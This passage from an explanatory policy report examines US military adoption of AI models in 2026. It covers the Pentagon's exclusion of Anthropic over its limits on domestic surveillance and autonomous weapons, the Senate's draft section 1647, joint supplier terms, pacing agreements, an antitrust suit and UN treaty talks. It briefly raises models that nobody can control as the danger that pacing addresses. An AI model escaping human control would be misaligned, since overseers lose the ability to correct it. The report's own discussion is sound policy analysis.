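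Patell and Guest examine the most dangerous version of this rivalry, in which a rival might attack first because it believes powerful AI will soon let the United States threaten its survival. They accept that this fear could be real, and that it could be mistaken, since such an advantage may be technically impossible. They propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. This strategy, which they call restraint, would not require the country to stop developing AI.

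It is hard to make the promise believable. One method is "tying hands", in which a government makes a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking the commitment, but would gain the equivalent of 100 by exploiting an overwhelming advantage. An aggressive government would make the promise as readily as a peaceful one and break it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Intentions also change, so a promise that one president sincerely makes may mean little under the next.

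Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make an attack harder as well as more embarrassing. A government could change who must approve the use of powerful AI, or the rules on going to war. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Some of the other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew that only the United States was about to gain such power. They think it would be more feasible if rivals were unsure, because even partial reassurance might stop them from attacking.

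The limits that suppliers fought over in 2026 would have done little to reassure Beijing, because Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans and its policy allowed offensive cyber operations. But if the Pentagon insists on models with no supplier limits, it can't point to a model's built-in refusals as evidence of restraint, which is one possible way to reassure a rival.

### Would supplier limits cost the United States its lead?

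Michael and Sankar have made this claim harder to defend. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with no operational impact, one company's limits never put the American lead at much risk. If losing Claude did hurt operations, the department caused some of the damage itself by removing the model from work Anthropic did not object to. Supporters of the Pentagon can reply that the switch went smoothly only because other companies accepted broader terms, and that the country would be in trouble if every supplier refused.

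That reply is right about dependence, but the government would then lose only the uses that every developer refused. Mass surveillance of Americans has no obvious use in a contest with China's armed forces. It might help catch some Chinese spies, but the government can investigate suspected spies without monitoring everyone else.

Delay is a better objection, because a lead of months is easy to lose, but most of the documented delay had other causes. ChatGPT and Grok took more than half a year to reach GenAI.mil after their makers agreed to drop their safeguards there, and the official who worked so much faster at home was complaining about government software. An administration worried about losing its lead could probably gain more by fixing these problems than by removing two red lines. Some of the delay also came from security testing, which is worth doing on a network that China would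 like to enter.

Faster is not always better in the use of force either. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. He is describing his own company's product, but if he is right, that person has about 14 seconds for each strike. Others may check the plan afterwards, but if they don't, a mistake such as targeting a school is more likely to go unnoticed.

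The claim is strongest for autonomous weapons. A drone that must wait for a human decision is useless when an enemy jams its signal, and a base under attack by hundreds of drones may not have enough people to approve every shot. If China fielded reliable weapons of this kind and the United States had none, American forces could lose battles. But a small specialised program may suit a drone better than a large language model like Claude, and Anthropic's limit would do the most harm only if the company kept it after Claude became reliable enough for the job.

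## Limits that would bind every supplier

When the Pentagon can replace any supplier that refuses, a limit works only if it also binds the replacements. Congress could write the limit into law, suppliers could all insist on the same terms, developers could agree to slow down, or governments could adopt international rules. Only a law or a treaty could restrain a company that wants no limits. A slowdown would delay better models but would not restrict what armed forces do with the models they already have.

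### The Senate committee's draft law

If Congress outlaws a use, it narrows every "any lawful use" contract at once, and nobody has to renegotiate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to set such limits in June, in section 1647 of its draft defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the language to a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), makes it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" with appropriate human oversight, and prohibits three uses.

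The clearest prohibition covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang points out that the committee did not also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have done.

The prohibition on autonomous weapons is much weaker. It covers lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is already the standard in Directive 3000.09. The committee added that operators should be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon should keep records of how it selected targets. But these requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several only "when appropriate given system design". The department could argue that a drone designed to fight without a radio link doesn't have to allow supervision.

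The third prohibition covers surveillance of people in the United States, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That phrase would include location records bought from a broker. However, the committee exempted "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Like a lawful-use contract, the ban therefore still allows any surveillance that is already legal, so it adds little to existing law. OpenAI's amended contract is stricter on this point.

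The surveillance ban also appears to contain a drafting error. A later subsection limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which, read literally, excludes a model used only for surveillance. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) considerably overstates what these clauses would do.

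### What the draft would change

The draft improves on the directive mainly by covering some decision support, namely AI that helps to validate a target, decide whether to attack it or work out how. This should include much of what Maven reportedly did in Iran. But the committee also exempted systems "that are not weapon systems", and the department could argue that this exemption covers targeting software on a server.

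| Point | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The department | Congress |
| Senior review, before development and before use | Three officials must agree | One official verifies, after consulting another |
| Software that supports targeting | Excluded if it isn't a weapon system | Covered, subject to a disputed exception |
| Urgent need | Deputy secretary can waive the review | No waiver procedure, but nothing may prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war |

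The senior review would be weaker than the directive's. It would rest with one official, either the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds, or someone else the defense secretary picks. But each verification would expire after three years, so the department would have to re-examine weapons it had already approved.

The draft would also require the department to keep a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, to help people learn from mistakes. It would include cases in which AI selected a target contrary to a commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. Section 1650 would require every AI vendor to attach clear sources to what its models produce, so a reviewer could see when a recommendation rested on an old record.

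Enforcement would depend on reviews and on annual reports to Congress. Section 1647 sets no penalty for breaking its rules. The testing office that would check the weapons faces a two-thirds cut under the Pentagon's budget request, according to Liang.

Neither section 1647 nor section 1653, which deals with human responsibility for the use of force, protects a supplier that turns down a contract term. The Pentagon can still exclude a company for refusing, as it did Anthropic, unless Congress changes the 2018 supply chain law or a court reads it differently. Congress could protect such suppliers by requiring evidence of deception before an exclusion, or by barring exclusions based on openly stated contract terms.

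### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House draft would give the Pentagon more freedom. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, it would give the department a year to update its own policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and ended each use of force. In the one-page summary in *FY27 NDAA*, the House Armed Services Committee promises to speed up autonomous systems and mentions no limits on them.

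The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both chambers' work. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each published a version that day, so the bill was not yet law. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final provisions might differ substantially from the drafts. Section 1647 is therefore evidence of what the Senate committee wanted, but it may not bind the Pentagon.

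Several senators introduced separate bills, including Senator Schiff's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026). Liang found the other Democratic proposals more specific about domestic surveillance than the committee's text. In October a bipartisan group proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described the accompanying guidance as voluntary. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

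Some requirements already apply to all suppliers' models. Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, the department must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that, and a specialised targeting tool could easily be one of them.

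The usual objection to legislation is that AI changes faster than Congress, so a detailed law could soon become useless or harmful. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting such a law expire after a year or two, which would force legislators to revisit it. An expiry date seems a good solution for rules on testing procedures, but it is less necessary for a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, since the reasons for that ban don't depend on how capable the models are.

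More seriously, legislators keep relying on the department's own rules. Section 1653 requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". On 5 June President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. If Congress ties a law to future directives, the department can loosen the law by rewriting the directive.

### The same terms for every supplier

Suppliers could achieve some of this without Congress. If every capable developer insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have nobody to switch to.

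OpenAI proposed a modest version of this idea when it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms as OpenAI. Other companies could have chosen those terms, but nothing would have stopped them from accepting weaker ones. No common standard has visibly emerged, and Google and xAI reportedly accepted weaker terms.

As Anthropic's February deadline approached, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against one another only while none of them knew where the others stood. Askell and colleagues described this problem of trust in 2019, and a public letter is a sensible way to reduce it.

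The letter did not produce a joint refusal. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and Google followed in April despite a separate letter from its own staff. But the February letter may have contributed to the public backlash that led OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance terms.

Critics of a joint refusal can object that the military could always get models elsewhere. xAI has shown little interest in limits, and the Pentagon can run openly available models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Supporters can reply that a joint refusal would still leave the military with fewer and perhaps weaker models, which would make the refused use slower or less reliable. As with one company's refusal, that could reduce the harm or increase it. Common terms would therefore affect military use directly, but only while the best suppliers all kept to them.

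### Agreements to slow development

Other proposals would limit how fast companies build new models, whoever the customer is. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay titled "We must pace the frontier". Under a pacing agreement, leading developers would hold back more capable models until safety work caught up, and each would do so because the others did. Formal modeling suggests this can work if companies can see one another's progress.

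Amodei and Altman had both agreed to admit outside evaluators. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Hassabis had earlier supported a pause, but only if every rival joined, which no single company can make happen. A statement by 1,386 employees added to the pressure, though employees can't commit their companies to a slowdown.

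Some critics think a slowdown would protect the leading companies. A leader that no longer has to race can spend less on computing and still keep its customers. If the rules also require expensive evaluations, a large company can afford them more easily than a start-up. Supporters can reply that the rules could apply only to the most capable models, which would give smaller companies a chance to catch up. This is a fair answer if an independent body, rather than the leading companies, sets the threshold.

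Pacing would do little to limit military use. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, so it would get fewer upgrades if companies released fewer models. But it could keep using the models already on its classified networks to rank targets or search Americans' location data. Pacing is meant to address the danger of models that nobody can control, and people who support it for that reason may not object to military sales.

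### Why joint restraint can be illegal

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers normally benefit when rivals race to offer a better product. If rivals agree to delay their products, customers wait longer and may pay more for what is available, much as they would if the companies had agreed to limit production.

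Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. That case closely resembles a joint refusal to supply the Pentagon, since the lawyers were competitors and their customer was a government. A court might treat AI companies that refused to support mass surveillance differently because they would not be asking for more money, but few company lawyers would want to take that risk.

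The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down or to refuse a use, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. Public statements by several chief executives that they would like to slow down are weak evidence of an agreement, though private talks about timing would be much stronger. The suit could discourage cooperation anyway, because a cautious company may avoid even lawful discussions while the case is pending.

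Lobbying for legislation is a safer way for companies to act together, because antitrust law generally lets competitors do it jointly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could ask Congress to prohibit the uses that all three say they oppose. If Congress agreed, the statute would bind xAI as well. If a developer publishes red lines but won't support putting them into law, outsiders have some reason to doubt how much it wants them.

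### International rules

A treaty would bind the governments that joined it, and they would have to control their own armed forces no matter which company supplied them. If China joined, the treaty could also address the complaint that American limits help China.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though governments have discussed these weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in late 2026 to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member, including the United States or Russia, can block an agreement.

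Most countries want further limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on them in a UN General Assembly committee, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The General Assembly can start negotiations without consensus, but it can't make a country join any resulting treaty.

Declarations on military AI are easier to agree on than binding limits, but much weaker. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed but which is not legally binding. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

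The binding international rules on AI mostly don't cover military use. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer can comply with it and still sell a model for choosing targets. The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes national defence. The law of war does apply to military AI, but it regulates how armed forces fight and doesn't specifically require suppliers to limit their models.

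Sceptics argue that a treaty would restrain only the countries that were already careful. They also argue that nobody could verify it, since a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight. Supporters cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, under which most of the world's governments destroyed their stocks even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. That precedent weakened in 2025, when several European countries decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

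A treaty would probably be most effective against weapons that attack people without any human decision, since many governments already want to prohibit them. It would not restrict an army's surveillance of its own citizens unless the negotiators included surveillance, and the UN talks are about weapons. Of these routes, only an act of Congress could limit the Pentagon's use of Americans' location data in a way that no supplier could bargain away.
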